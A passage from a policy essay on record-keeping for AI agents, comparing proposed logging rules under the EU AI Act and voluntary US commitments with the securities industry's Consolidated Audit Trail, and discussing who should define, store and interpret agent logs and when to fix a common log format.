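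The companies keep the logs, and authorities can ask for them, so the arrangement is closer to blue sheets than to the CAT. The three articles don't require companies to share a code when one agent hands work to another. Even if the travel-booking agents counted as high-risk, each company could comply while keeping a log that nobody could link to the other's. The postponed duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

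Technical standards will probably supply the missing detail. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Industry experts do much of the work on standards committees, so the companies that will keep the logs help decide what goes in them, much as the exchanges did with the CAT.

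Other efforts are less strict. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that more than 100 participants first drew up in 2025, includes work on monitoring AI systems after release but doesn't require companies to keep logs. In the United States, six large technology companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These commitments are voluntary, and unless the standards specify which records to keep, an auditor can examine only those a company has chosen to make.

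### When a company keeps and interprets its own records

The CAT at least divides the work among separate organizations. A broker reports an order, FINRA's subsidiary links that report to other firms' reports, and an investigator at the SEC or an exchange interprets the result. For most AI agents, one company decides what to record, stores the records and explains them to everyone else.

The CAT collected more data than regulators needed because the SEC could demand it at other people's expense. AI companies will probably have the opposite problem and record too little, because they pay for their own logs and may suffer if the logs reveal a mistake. They also have some reasons to keep good records, since their engineers need them to fix faults and their business customers may insist on them. But engineers can repair a fault without knowing which traveller lost $300, and companies design their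 logs without asking customers for their opinion.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the incident, investigated it and wrote the account that the Australian government received. The account may well have been accurate, but Services Australia had to rely on it for anything that its own server hadn't recorded, including the agent's instructions.

A company can store its own records without having sole control over what must be recorded or how the records are interpreted. For the travel booking, an outside body could set the short list of required events, and both companies could store their own logs. If the traveller disputed the $900 charge, an independent investigator could read the relevant part of both logs. The companies would still explain their systems, because an outsider might misread a log without their help, but they wouldn't be the only ones interpreting it.

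The outside body should be set up to avoid the CAT's voting problem. If each company had a vote, a large AI developer could gain several through its subsidiaries, so votes should go to corporate groups. Airlines, payment firms and users' representatives should have some of them. A payment firm would want a clear record of who authorised a charge, while a consumer group might ask why the log needs the traveller's name at all. The developers would still need a strong presence, since they know what their software can record.

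### Fixing a format early or late

If companies wait too long to agree on a log format, each will build its own. Twenty companies with different formats would need 20 × 19 = 380 one-way converters to read each other's logs directly. With a common format, they would need 40, one into it and one out of it for each company. An investigator who only reads their logs would need 20 converters, so waiting is less of a problem for a regulator with few companies to watch than for companies that deal with each other daily.

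Waiting also makes firms more committed to their existing practices. When the SEC adopted Rule 613, firms and exchanges had already invested for years in their existing codes and formats, and much of the later argument was about how many they could keep.

But a format set early can lock in requirements based on wrong predictions. The CAT's plan set its requirements for options quotes when there were far fewer quotes, and firms got no large relief from them until eight years later. AI agents are changing faster than stock markets did. For example, a format designed around a model's written reasoning would already be losing some of its value as more of models' reasoning is hidden.

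The CAT's operators reduced this risk by keeping the worked examples, which they revise often, separate from the plan. Changing the plan required a filing and usually an SEC order. A law on AI agents could likewise require a record of who delegated a task and with what limits, and leave the field names to a document its editors can update. Each log entry should include its format version so an investigator can still read it after the format changes.

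Companies should agree early to record the few facts they would otherwise lose, even if they are still arguing about what to call them. If two companies use different names for a payment, someone can write a converter years later and apply it to old logs, but no converter can recover the handover code or the $600 limit if the second company never recorded them.
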